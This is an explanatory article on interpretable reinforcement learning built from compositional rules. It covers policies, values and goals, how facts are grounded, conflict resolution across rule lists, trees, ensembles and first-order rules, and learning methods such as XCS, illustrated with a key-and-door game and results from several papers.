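# Compositional rules for interpretable and recombinable reinforcement learning policies

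## What policies, values and rules are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in its environment. Instead of being shown the right action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each attempt and shifts towards the actions that lead to larger total rewards. Such agents have learned to play Go and video games and to control robots. In most of the famous cases, a neural network stores what the agent has learned as a great many numbers, and a person can't readily tell from them why the agent acts as it does.

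Compositional rules are another way to write down what an agent does, what it predicts, or what its purpose is. A rule joins a condition to a consequence, as in "if an enemy is near, jump", and the condition is made of named yes-or-no statements about the current situation. Anyone who knows the statements can read the rule and build new rules from them. A readable rule can still describe the agent incorrectly, and the risk depends a good deal on which part of the agent it describes.

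### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. At every step the agent observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent doesn't know the reward function or the transition function at the start, so it has to learn.

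An agent's *policy* is its mapping from situations to actions. It can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, usually measured by the discounted return, which is the reward on the next step, plus γ times the reward on the step after that, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward on the tenth step is multiplied by about 0.39.

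The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Action values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *r* the reward that follows, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action that the policy π picks there. The value of taking *a* in *s* equals the reward on this step plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

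In the key-and-door game, a small platform game used here as an example, the agent must pick up a key and carry it to a door while avoiding a moving enemy. It can go left, go right, jump or stand still. The game is a simplified version of GetOut, a test environment that *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) adapted from an existing set of games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the door with the key gives a reward of 10, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

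Suppose the agent is two steps to the left of the door, has the key, has no enemy nearby, and follows a policy of walking to the door. Going right gives a reward of 0 on this step and 10 on the next, so its action value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left delays the reward of 10 until the fourth step, so its action value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value will go right.

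Both numbers depend on the policy. In the same game with the same reward, both would be 0 if the agent's policy were to stand still forever after its first move, because one step isn't enough to reach the door.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

In a game this small, a table could hold an action value for every state and action. Larger problems have too many states for that, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to approximate the policy or the action values. The network takes the state as a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this over several layers until it has a score for each action. Each step is simple arithmetic, but training adjusts all the weights together to increase reward, and nothing pushes any single weight to represent a concept people have a word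 for. For example, the information that an enemy is near may be spread over hundreds of weights that are also used for other things.

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests of interpretability. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through it by hand, and *decomposable* if a person can intuitively understand each input, parameter and calculation. Simulatability depends largely on size, so a very deep decision tree can fail the test and a network with only a few hidden units can pass it. A policy made of rules is therefore not automatically readable, and one with four thousand rules probably isn't. Ordinary networks have more trouble with decomposability, and giving them readable inputs does not make them decomposable.

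In the game GetOut, for example, Delfosse and colleagues gave all their agents, including the neural ones, descriptions of the objects instead of raw pixels. For a state in which the agent had no key and the key was to its right, they calculated how strongly a neural agent's output responded to a small change in each input. The highest scores went to the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal velocity (1.21), the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). The agent's own horizontal position was not among them, although the agent needs it to tell whether the key is to the left or the right. The same sort of calculation on their rule-based agent picked out "does not have the key" and "the key is on the right".

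That is only one state, and the people who built the rule-based agent chose it. Sensitivity to a small change is also only a rough substitute for a reason. Still, it would be hard to work out from those four numbers alone why the neural agent moves the way it does.

### Rules, and what makes them compositional

A *fact*, which logicians call a predicate, is a named yes-or-no statement about the current state. The key-and-door game needs four of them: `enemy_near`, `has_key`, `key_left` (the key is to the agent's left) and `door_right` (the door is to its right). A *rule* is a condition built from facts, joined to an action or to a number added to a value. Three rules go a long way in this game:

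- **R1:** if `enemy_near`, jump.
- **R2:** if `key_left` and not `has_key`, go left.
- **R3:** if `has_key` and `door_right`, go right.

R1 to R3 are, in simpler notation, three of the five rules that NUDGE, a system built by Delfosse and colleagues, learned for GetOut. The other two send the agent right towards a key and left towards a door. Similar rules appear in other games. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of picking up a key if it has the same colour as the door. In that paper, the rules form a partial policy that steers a neural agent towards promising actions. Because the partial policy may be inaccurate, the method gives it a confidence level below 1.

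*Compositional* is a term from the philosophy of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an expression is compositional when the meanings of its parts and the way they are joined determine the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* specifies that the meaning must depend only on those two things, so the context and the speaker's intentions cannot contribute directly. The principle can also apply beyond sentences, as on road signs, where a red circle with a diagonal bar contributes more or less the same meaning whether it lies over a left-turn arrow or a truck.

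The meaning of an expression depends on how its parts are joined as well as on the parts themselves. The string "not `has_key` and `key_left`" can be read in two ways. If "not" applies only to `has_key`, the string is the condition of R2, which holds in 4 of the 16 possible combinations of the four facts. If "not" applies to the whole of "`has_key` and `key_left`", the condition holds in 12 of the 16. English often leaves this kind of ambiguity unresolved. The designer of an artificial language can stipulate which reading is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designers often shape the syntax of such languages to match the meanings. Philosophers disagree about how far natural languages are compositional, but a rule language can be designed to be compositional.

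A reader who understands `enemy_near` and `has_key` also understands "`enemy_near` and `has_key`" on first sight. A condition can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so *n* facts give 3ⁿ conditions. The game's four facts give 81 conditions, and ten facts would give 59,049. (Each count includes one condition that ignores every fact and so always holds.) A reader needs only ten definitions to understand all 59,049 conditions, but a learning algorithm has to search among them, and their number triples with every new fact.

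Rules combined into a policy can conflict or leave some states uncovered. Of the 16 combinations of facts, R1 matches in 8, R2 in 4 and R3 in 4. In four combinations, R1 matches together with R2 or R3, and one rule selects a jump while the other selects a walk. In four others no rule matches, for instance when there is no enemy, the agent has no key and the key isn't to its left. *Coverage*, the share of states in which at least one rule matches, is therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%. That figure assumes that all combinations are equally common, but in actual play they would not be, and some may never occur. It is also unclear what `key_left` should mean once the agent is holding the key.

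So the meaning of R2's condition is fixed, but R2's effect on behaviour depends on whether R1 also matches and on the *conflict resolution*, the procedure that decides what happens when several matching rules conflict. R1, R2 and R3 do not define a policy without this procedure, so a set of rules is compositional as a policy only if the procedure counts as part of the structure.

Learning rules from reward is older than deep learning. In 1976 John Holland conceived a "cognitive system" in which a population of readable if-then rules would adapt to an environment that gave only infrequent reward. The first version, Cognitive System One, was overly complex and gave inconsistent results, but it led to a family of methods called learning classifier systems. The best known of these, XCS, dates from 1995. Classifier systems traditionally write a condition as a string of 0, 1 and #, where # means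 "ignore this one". These three options at each position give the 3ⁿ count. Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens introduced relational reinforcement learning in 2001. As Saulières (2026) describes it in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent reasons about objects and the relations between them instead of raw data. Explicit rules are still uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. In a review of more than 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024, Saulières lists 12 works that learn a policy directly as rules and two that fit rules to imitate an opaque policy. Another 27 use decision trees, whose branches can also be read as rules.

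### Policy, value and goal

Rules in the same vocabulary can describe three different things about an agent, and they look confusingly alike. The goal rule in this table needs one extra fact, `at_door`.

| | What the rule describes | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the agent does | If `has_key` and `door_right`, go right | The agent does something else |
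| Value | What return the agent expects | If `has_key` and `door_right`, add 5 to the value of going right | The agent's estimate is different |
| Goal | What earns reward | If `at_door` and `has_key`, pay 10 | The environment pays something else |

Glanois and colleagues divide things slightly differently. They group policies and value functions under decision-making, and treat the goal as part of a "preference model", which may be an ordinary reward function or something more abstract, such as a logic program. It also helps to separate policy from value, because values can easily change while the policy stays the same. If the reward at the door doubles from 10 to 20, the action values in the earlier example rise from 9 and 7.29 to 18 and 14.58, but the agent still goes right. Its policy rules are unchanged, so nobody could tell from them that the reward had doubled.

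A policy doesn't determine the agent's goal either. If the door is always at the right-hand edge of the level during training, one agent could be rewarded for reaching the door with the key and another for reaching that edge with the key, and R3 would describe both equally well. The agents would behave differently only in a level where the door is somewhere else, and a person who had read R3 as a statement of purpose would be wrong about one of them.

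Sometimes the fault is in the goal. Suppose a designer, hoping to encourage the agent, gives it a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds the key, and 5 for leaving through the door, which ends the game. With γ at 0.9, holding the key for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. That is more than the agent can get by leaving, so a well-trained agent will pick up the key and never leave. Its policy would contain a rule like "if `has_key`, stand still", which looks like a failure to learn. The goal rules show that the agent learned well and that the designer rewarded the wrong behaviour.

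The word "value" can also mislead. A learned value is a prediction of reward, not a moral value or a preference that anyone, including the agent, has stated. Suppose the enemy patrols just in front of the door. The agent will then usually meet the enemy shortly before collecting its reward of 10, so training might well produce the value rule "if `enemy_near`, add 3". This rule is a sound forecast, since reward does tend to follow, but it is not evidence that the agent likes enemies. The forecast can also be wrong, particularly in situations the agent seldom met in training, and a rule that faithfully represents a bad estimate is just as easy to read as one that represents a good estimate.

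## Choosing the facts and the form of the rules

The four facts used in R1, R2 and R3 were given in advance. In practice, someone has to choose which facts the rules may mention and supply a procedure that determines from sensor data whether each one is true. Someone also has to decide how the agent picks one action when several rules match. A bad choice in either case can make a policy misleading even when every rule is short and clear.

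### Where the facts come from

The simplest way to get a fact is to have a programmer write it. A function for `enemy_near` might take the positions of the agent and the enemy and return "true" if they are less than 40 pixels apart. NUDGE relies on hand-written facts like this. The method in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* also needs its facts, and a procedure for checking them, before training starts. Its list of facts can be incomplete because a neural network makes the final decision and the rules only guide it. But a policy made only of rules can't distinguish an enemy on the ground from one passing overhead if none of its facts describes the enemy's height.

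A function like this needs positions, but a camera or a game screen supplies only pixels. An object detector, usually a neural network, can convert the image into a list of objects with their types and positions. Researchers who work with Atari games can skip this step by using OCAtari, a tool that reads nearly perfect position data from the game's memory. A robot has no such memory to read, so good results with OCAtari don't show how well the same rules would work with a detector that sometimes misses the enemy.

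When the inputs are continuous readings such as speed or distance, a designer can divide their ranges into bins. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues, 2015) describes a version in which a condition sets a lower and an upper limit for every reading, and the rule matches when all the readings lie within their limits. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses single thresholds instead.

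Limits like these are easy to read, but they can only mark out boxes. Suppose the sensors report the horizontal and vertical distances to the enemy separately. "Within 40 pixels" is then a circle around the agent, and the smallest box that contains it has about 27% more area, so an enemy 56 pixels away in a corner of the box counts as near. A learner can approximate the circle more closely with many small boxes, but Shoeleh and colleagues report that XCSF, a variant of XCS, needs an enormous number of rules to do this accurately. Researchers have also tried ellipses and polygons as conditions. These fit better, but few people could picture a condition given as a centre, a stretch in each direction and an angle of rotation. Here it would be simpler to add the straight-line distance as another reading, since a single threshold on it gives the exact circle.

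A threshold also makes behaviour change abruptly. The agent leaps when an enemy is 39 pixels away but walks on when it is 41 pixels away. Fuzzy logic softens this change by allowing degrees of truth, so "near" might be true to degree 0.5 for an enemy at 41 pixels. Methods that train rules by gradient descent also use degrees of truth, because a small change in a fact then produces a small change in behaviour. However, many rules can then partly match at the same time, which makes the policy harder to read.

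A network can learn the facts too. Concept bottleneck agents, for example, have a layer of named concepts that every decision must pass through.

### Grounding, and facts that don't match their names

*Grounding* is the link between a fact's name and the sensor data that make it true. (In logic, the word also means replacing variables with particular objects.) Grounding typically fails when the data that make a fact true don't match what its name suggests. A rule that uses the fact then reads well but describes the agent incorrectly.

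Even a simple phrase may need a different grounding in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, the player counts as left of a ladder only when standing on the same platform. In Seaquest, an underwater game, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of" is relative to the midpoint between two flags.

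Learning from reward may not give the agent the right version of a fact, because reward depends on what the agent does, and the fact's name has no effect on that. Suppose `key_left` appears only in R2, and training can freely change when it is true. Training will then tend to make it true whenever the agent has no key and going left leads to more reward. If the key is on a ledge to the right and the only ladder up to it is on the left, `key_left` will probably be true. The agent plays better as a result, but R2 still reads "if the key is to the left and you don't have it, go left", even though the key is to the right.

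GRAIL learns from reward but adds a hint about what the words mean. First, a large language model (Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o) writes a short Python function for each fact. The function takes the horizontal and vertical offset between the player and an object, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how true the fact is. This is only a general guess. A small neural network with the same two inputs then learns the version that the agent actually uses, by minimising

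$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + c\left(1 - d\,\frac{t}{T}\right)L_{\text{hint}}$$

Here *L*<sub>reward</sub> is the ordinary training loss for the policy, and *L*<sub>hint</sub> measures how much the network's output differs from that of the language model's function over a 49 × 49 grid of offsets. The number *c* sets the weight of the hint, and *t* is the current training step out of *T*. The hint's weight falls to zero by the end of training if *d* is 1 and stays constant if *d* is 0.

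Learning the facts and the weights of the rules together would be circular. The agent can't tell which rules are useful until their facts mean something, and the facts get feedback only through the rules. So Shindo and colleagues first trained the facts in simplified games with no enemies, fixed rule weights and reward only for major achievements. These were the average scores:

| Source of the facts' grounding | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
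|---|---|---|
| None (a neural network plays alone) | 1045 | 453 |
| Experts write it by hand | 3683 | 983 |
| Language model's guess, unchanged (GPT-4o / Claude) | 1112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| Learning from reward, without the hint | 1280 | 953 |
| GRAIL (GPT-4o / Claude) | 3540 / 3625 | 874 / 981 |

The scores for hand-written facts come from an earlier paper on BlendRL, the system that GRAIL extends. In Kangaroo, GRAIL almost matches the experts, while neither the guess nor the reward helps much alone. In Seaquest, learning from reward without any hint does about as well as everything else, so the score is very weak evidence of whether the facts mean what their names suggest. In Skiing, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, learning improved on Claude's guess (−5021 against −5388) but not on GPT-4o's (−5253 against −5171). Each figure comes from three training runs, so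 the smaller differences may be noise.

Shindo and colleagues then froze the facts, restored the enemies and let a neural network share control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude had the highest score, 8155, but it reached the goal at the top only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with its hand-written facts. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4706, but it never rescued all the divers, which GRAIL with GPT-4o did 1.05 times per game. It's hard to tell from these results which facts are better, because the top scorer in each game completed the goal less often than another system, and because the neural network may be compensating for bad facts.

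Looking at the facts directly is more informative. Since each one depends on only two numbers, a heatmap can show how true it is for every position of the player. `left_of_ladder` was sometimes true next to an unrelated ladder on another platform. `on_ladder` tended to be truer near the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned such a large reward. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically arise when the hint is too weak. People can also get the grounding wrong. The heatmap for BlendRL's hand-written `close_by_enemy` in Seaquest was nearly uniform, so the fact barely distinguished close from far.

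Making the hint stronger won't solve everything. In Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its facts moved away from the language model's versions. In Skiing, `left_of_flag` came to mean roughly "to the left of the flag and still uphill of it", which makes sense because a skier has to steer before reaching the gate. Someone who knew only the name would mispredict some of the turns, so every learned fact should come with a definition or a heatmap. GRAIL automates only the grounding, and people or other programs must supply the list of facts, the rules and the object positions.

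### Six forms of rules

Several forms of policy can use the same facts, but the forms differ in how much a person can learn from one rule without reading the others.

| Form | How it reaches a decision | What a person can read in isolation | What a person can change without affecting the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered rule set | Every matching rule proposes an action, and a separate procedure settles conflicts | A rule's condition and the action it proposes | Any rule that never matches together with a rule for another action |
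| Rule list | The first matching rule decides | The first rule | The last rule before the default |
| Decision tree | The agent answers one question after another until it reaches an action | A complete path from the first question to an action | The action at the end of a path |
| Rule ensemble | Matching rules add numbers to the actions' scores, and the highest total wins | The size of a rule's contribution | Usually nothing, as any change alters the totals wherever the rule contributes |
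| First-order rules | The agent tries actual objects in place of the variables, then proceeds as in a set, list or ensemble | One rule, for all objects at once | The objects in the game; for rules, it depends on the underlying form |
| Program | The agent runs instructions, which may loop or store results | A function that shares no data with the rest | The inside of such a function, if its results stay the same |

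A tree always gives exactly one answer because each state follows exactly one path, but that path can include tests that don't affect the answer. Suppose a tree for the key-and-door game first tests `has_key` and then tests `enemy_near` on both branches. An agent that has the key and meets an enemy follows the path "`has_key`, `enemy_near`, jump". A person reading this path would think the key has something to do with the jump, but the agent would have jumped without the key.

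Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that paths in real decision trees can contain redundant conditions. In their example from a tic-tac-toe dataset, an input has five features, but the values of two of them are enough to guarantee the answer. There is no general limit to how much of a path can be redundant. They also argue that people usually can't find the shorter explanation by looking at the tree, so a program has to compute it.

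Trees are also awkward to extend. R1 is one rule in a rule set, but it takes up two branches in this tree, so changing what the agent does near enemies requires editing both.

### When two rules disagree

When `enemy_near`, `has_key` and `door_right` are all true, R1 and R3 match. R1 proposes jumping and R3 proposes going right. R2 doesn't match, because the agent already has the key.

In a rule list with the order R1, R2, R3, the agent jumps. With R3 at the top, it walks right, into the enemy.

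If each matching rule casts one vote, the result is a 1–1 tie and the designer needs a way to break it. Adding a rule R4, "if `enemy_near` and `has_key`, jump", breaks the tie, and the agent jumps. In a list, R4 would have no effect anywhere below R1, because R1 matches whenever R4 does. A logically redundant rule can therefore change the behaviour of a voting policy, and a learning algorithm that produces five versions of the same rule gives that rule five votes.

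In a rule ensemble, each rule needs a number to add to an action's score. Suppose the ensemble leaves out R4, R1 adds 4 to jumping, and R3 adds 5 to going right. The agent goes right and walks into the enemy. Raising R1's number to 6 makes it jump instead. Then someone adds R5, "if `has_key`, add 2 to going right", to make the agent hurry to the door. When the agent has the key, going right scores 7 and jumping scores 6, so it walks into enemies again, even though R5's condition doesn't involve enemies.

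*Early prediction of moderate-to-severe condition of inhalation-induced acute respiratory distress syndrome* uses a rule ensemble that averages ten rules to predict a dangerous lung condition. One rule gives 0.447 if the patient's mean heart rate is below 102 and 0.94 otherwise. A reader can tell from this rule that crossing that limit changes the predicted probability by about 0.05, whatever the other nine rules contribute, but can't tell whether the patient is in danger. Deleting the rule would change the prediction for every patient, because each rule contributes a number even when its condition is false.

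XCS also uses a weighted average. Each rule predicts a return, and for each action XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules, giving more weight to rules that have predicted accurately. The numbers in XCS are therefore estimates of value, like those in the additive value rules that later methods use to explain a network. The 4 and 5 in the example above are only scores for choosing an action, not forecasts of reward.

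Conflict resolution can also involve chance. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) gives an example with two actions, where the rule for one matches to degree 0.5 and the rule for the other doesn't match at all. A softmax turns these degrees into probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The agent therefore has a 38% chance of taking an action whose rule doesn't apply, which a reader couldn't tell from the rules alone.

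Many supposedly unordered rule sets have an implicit order. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) compares 15 earlier rule-learning methods, nine of which produce rule sets. Four of the nine rank the matching rules by a measure such as accuracy and apply the top one. Where rules overlap, such a set works like an ordered list, but the ranking is hidden from the reader. Three others avoid conflict by having rules for only one answer, and the remaining two take weighted averages.

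Yang and van Leeuwen's own method does not rank the rules. In their example, one rule gives a 72% chance of delay for flights in winter snow, and another gives 35% for evening flights from large hubs. For a flight that meets both conditions, the method uses the share of delayed flights among all those that meet at least one. Both rules keep their written meaning. Training also favours overlapping rules that roughly agree, because disagreement makes the predictions worse.

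This works well for probabilities, but it doesn't transfer easily to actions. There is no useful compromise between jumping and walking into an enemy, so R1 should override R3 when an enemy is near. A designer who wants the rules to work in any order can write that exception into R3: "if `has_key` and `door_right` and not `enemy_near`, go right". With the same condition added to R2, no two rules ever match together, so a list, a vote and a sum of positive scores would all choose the same action. However, the rules are longer, and anyone who adds a fourth has to check it against the other three.

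That check should cover states the agent has never met. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev criticise an earlier method for looking for overlaps only among the examples in its dataset, since new inputs can still trigger two conflicting rules. Similarly, if the agent never met an enemy on its way to the door during training, a check limited to its training states would miss the conflict between R1 and R3. With four facts, a program can check all 16 combinations. With 30 facts there are more than a billion, so it needs a more efficient method than checking each one. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no rigorous method that guarantees a rule set with full coverage and no conflicts.

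### Why position matters in a rule list

In a list, a rule gets its turn only if every rule above it has failed to match. If *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the conditions as written, the *k*-th rule really has the condition

$$c_k \wedge \neg c_1 \wedge \neg c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg c_{k-1}$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The twentieth rule in a list comes with nineteen unwritten exceptions.

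When the rules are ordered R1, R2, R3, the written condition of R3 holds in 4 of the 16 combinations of facts, but R3 sets the action in only 2 of them, because R1 matches first in the two with an enemy nearby. If R3 moves to the top, it sets the action in all 4, and R1 does so in 6 instead of 8, though the wording of both rules is unchanged. Order matters only between rules that can match together and choose different actions. Swapping R2 and R3 therefore changes nothing, since one requires the key and the other requires its absence.

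Deleting a rule can have surprising effects for the same reason. Without R1, R2 takes over 2 of R1's 8 combinations, R3 takes over another 2, and no rule matches the remaining 4.

The unwritten exceptions also affect explanations. Suppose the agent goes right because R3 matched, and someone asks why. A sufficient explanation has to include that no enemy was near, as well as that the agent had the key and the door was to the right, because the agent would have jumped if an enemy had been near. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that finding a sufficient explanation with nothing superfluous is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every long list. However, SAT solvers, which are programs that search for combinations of true and false that satisfy a logical formula, found explanations very efficiently for the lists in the paper's experiments.

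### What variables add

In DoorKey, a small grid game, the agent has to pick up a key of the same colour as a locked door, open the door and reach a goal. With facts such as `red_key` and `red_door`, the agent needs a separate rule for picking up each colour of key. A game with six colours therefore needs six of these rules, and each added colour requires another.

First-order rules have variables, which can stand for any object. The pick-up rule that *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses can be written like this:

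> pick up X, if X is a key, Y is a door, X and Y have the same colour, and the agent is carrying nothing

This one rule covers every colour, including colours that weren't in the game during training. It can do so because `samecolor(X, Y)` is a fact about two objects at once. If the only colour facts were "X is red" and "X is blue", the policy would still need a separate rule for each colour, even with variables.

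Hazra and De Raedt tested how well such rules work when the environment changes. Their system, DERRL, learned first-order rules for DoorKey and scored 0.80 on average, where reaching the goal is worth 1. An ordinary neural network scored higher, at 0.90. When they added more keys and doors of varying colours, the rules still scored 0.78, but the network fell to 0.20. A graph network, a type of neural network suited to objects and relations, fell from 0.75 to 0.35. The rules held up partly because the people who set up the experiment had supplied `samecolor` and high-level actions such as "go to this object", which left little for DERRL to learn.

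People can sometimes tell from reading a first-order rule where it will fail. In Blocks World, a game about stacking blocks, DERRL learned to move block X onto block Y if both are at the top of their stacks and the goal is to have X on Y. An earlier system, NLRL, learned a rule that checks only that X is at the top, so it should fail when something is on Y. Hazra and De Raedt report that it can't solve arrangements where Y is underneath X. On new starting arrangements, NLRL scored 0.70 and DERRL scored 0.97.

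Adding variables to a rule can make it slower to check. To check a rule with *v* variables, the agent may have to try every assignment of *N* objects to those variables, which is on the order of *N*<sup>v</sup> combinations. With ten objects, two variables give 100 combinations and three give 1000. This hardly matters in small games. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that checking its rules added between 1.3% and 5% to the training time, with only a few objects in view.

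A single rule can now also conflict with itself. If there is a red door with a red key and a blue door with a blue key, the pick-up rule matches twice and proposes two different actions. The rule doesn't specify which door to open first, which matters if one of them leads to a dead end. Conflict resolution therefore has to choose between objects as well as between rules.

### What the form costs in size

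*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* points out that "and", "or" and "not" are enough to express any yes-or-no function of the facts. However, some functions may need many rules.

Suppose a corridor lamp has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. The agent should walk when the lamp is on and wait when it is off, and its facts are the positions of the ten switches. With rules of the form "if this and this and not that, walk", it needs 512 rules, one for each combination of positions in which the lamp is on. Each rule has to include all ten switches, because flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on.

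A rule that ignores one switch would match some states with the lamp on and others with it off, because flipping that switch changes the lamp but not whether the rule matches. So every correct rule has to mention all ten switches, which means it covers only one combination. Half of the 1024 combinations have an odd number of switches up, so the agent needs 512 rules. For *n* facts it needs 2<sup>n−1</sup> rules, so each extra fact doubles the number.

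A decision tree is no better, since it must test all ten switches on every path and so has 1024 paths. An ensemble with one number per switch also fails, because raising a switch would have to increase the score for walking in some states and lower it in others, and a fixed number can't do both. But a program needs only a few lines. It starts with the answer "off", goes through the switches, and reverses the answer each time it finds one that is up. The same lines work for a thousand switches. Hazra and De Raedt use loops in a similar way when they rewrite the rules for a number game as a program that keeps adding or subtracting until it reaches the target.

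A light sensor could also give the agent the fact `lamp_on`, and one rule would then replace all 512. A policy that needs a huge number of rules may be missing a fact, which is worth checking before moving to a more powerful form of rule.

### Choosing a form

The choice between an unordered set of rules and an ordered list depends mainly on what people will do with the rules. If they will check rules one at a time, the rules should be unordered, and any that overlap should agree. If some rules must always take priority, a list is the natural choice because it shows which rules come first. A list should be short, or at least have its important rules near the top. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological studies in which people quickly understood explanations of this kind, at least when the explanations contained relatively few conditions.

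A decision tree suits people who want to follow one decision from start to finish and need a guarantee that every state leads to an action. It's a poor choice if they will copy single paths out of it as explanations, unless a program first removes the irrelevant conditions. An ensemble is more natural when many weak considerations add up and none should determine the action alone, provided someone retests the whole policy after each change.

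If objects in a task come and go, or if the same relation holds between many pairs of them, first-order rules avoid a lot of repetition. Tasks that involve counting, repeating or remembering call for a program. Programs are the hardest form to check, because a later step can depend on anything an earlier step has stored.

A designer can also combine forms. In the key-and-door game, R1 could come first in a list, with an ensemble below it to choose among the other actions when no enemy is near. However people adjusted the ensemble's numbers, the agent would still jump whenever `enemy_near` was true. But it would be safe from enemies only if `enemy_near` were true at the right moments.

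## Learning rules directly from reward

A reward is a single number that doesn't identify which rule led to it or what a better rule would look like. A neural network can improve through small changes to thousands of weights, but a rule's condition can't be changed gradually, because it either includes a test such as `has_key` or leaves it out.

There are two main ways around this. Evolutionary methods change rules at random and keep the rules that perform well. Differentiable logic gives each candidate rule an adjustable weight during training, then turns the weights back into plain rules where possible. Many newer systems also leave part of the decision to a neural network, so a reader needs to know which part the rules still control.

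### XCS

XCS keeps a population of rules. Besides its condition and action, each rule has a predicted return *p*, an estimate *ε* of how far off that prediction usually is, and a fitness *F*. Stein, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay*, describe a learning cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. XCS finds all the rules whose conditions hold in the current state. These are the *match set*.
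2. For each action, XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules that propose it, giving fitter rules more weight. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.
3. The matching rules that proposed the chosen action become the *action set*.
4. Once the agent reaches the next state, XCS calculates a target *P* for the rules in that action set. The target is the reward plus γ times the highest average prediction in the new state.
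5. XCS moves each rule's error estimate and prediction a fraction β of the way towards what just happened:

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta\,(|P - p| - \varepsilon), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta\,(P - p)$$

6. Every so often, a genetic algorithm copies fit rules from the action set, mixes their conditions, makes a few random changes and adds the offspring to the population. If the population is over its limit, XCS deletes some rules.

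Suppose β is 0.2 and the agent, holding the key two steps from the door, goes right. One rule in the action set predicted 5, with an estimated error of 2. The reward is 0 and the best average in the next state is 10, so the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rule's prediction was 4 too low, so its error estimate rises to 2.4 and its prediction to 5.8.

Fitness depends on accuracy, not on the size of the predicted return. A rule has an accuracy of 1 if its error is below a threshold *ε*<sub>0</sub>. Above the threshold, its accuracy is

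$$\kappa = \alpha\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

where α and ν are settings that determine how sharply accuracy falls. XCS then moves the rule's fitness towards its accuracy relative to the other rules in the action set.

This means that not every rule can be read as advice. If walking into an enemy always ends the game with no reward, "if `enemy_near`, go right" with a prediction of 0 is a perfectly accurate rule, and XCS will keep it. XCS tries to learn about every action in every state, including the bad ones, and this rule is useful because its low prediction stops the agent from going right.

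R3 has the opposite problem. Going right with the key is always good when no enemy is near, but the return is 10 from one step away from the door, 9 from two steps and only about 3.9 from ten. If the agent crosses all ten steps in every game, the best single prediction is about 6.5, which is wrong by 1.7 on average. With *ε*<sub>0</sub> at 1, α at 0.1 and ν at 5, R3 has an accuracy of about 0.007. If the agent has facts about its distance from the door, XCS will tend to replace R3 with several rules for different distances, all with the same action. The XCSF variant can avoid some of this splitting by calculating each prediction from the state instead of storing one number.

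This approach uses no network, and the designer supplies only the readings and the actions. But since the rules describe values, to predict what the agent will do, a person has to find all the matching rules and work out the averages.

Stein and colleagues tried to make XCS learn faster by storing past steps and learning from random samples of them, a technique known as experience replay. It helped a lot in tasks with a single decision. In tasks that need long chains of actions, where XCS already struggles, it could make matters worse. (Other researchers have given XCS reusable pieces of conditions, called code fragments, that it can carry from one task to another.)

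### Evolving whole rule sets

Rules in XCS compete individually, while the other branch of classifier systems, called Pittsburgh-style, evolves complete rule sets. Each set plays some games, and its fitness is its average return. An accurate rule about a bad action has no special advantage, since it doesn't help the set win. The drawback is that testing one candidate can take several whole games.

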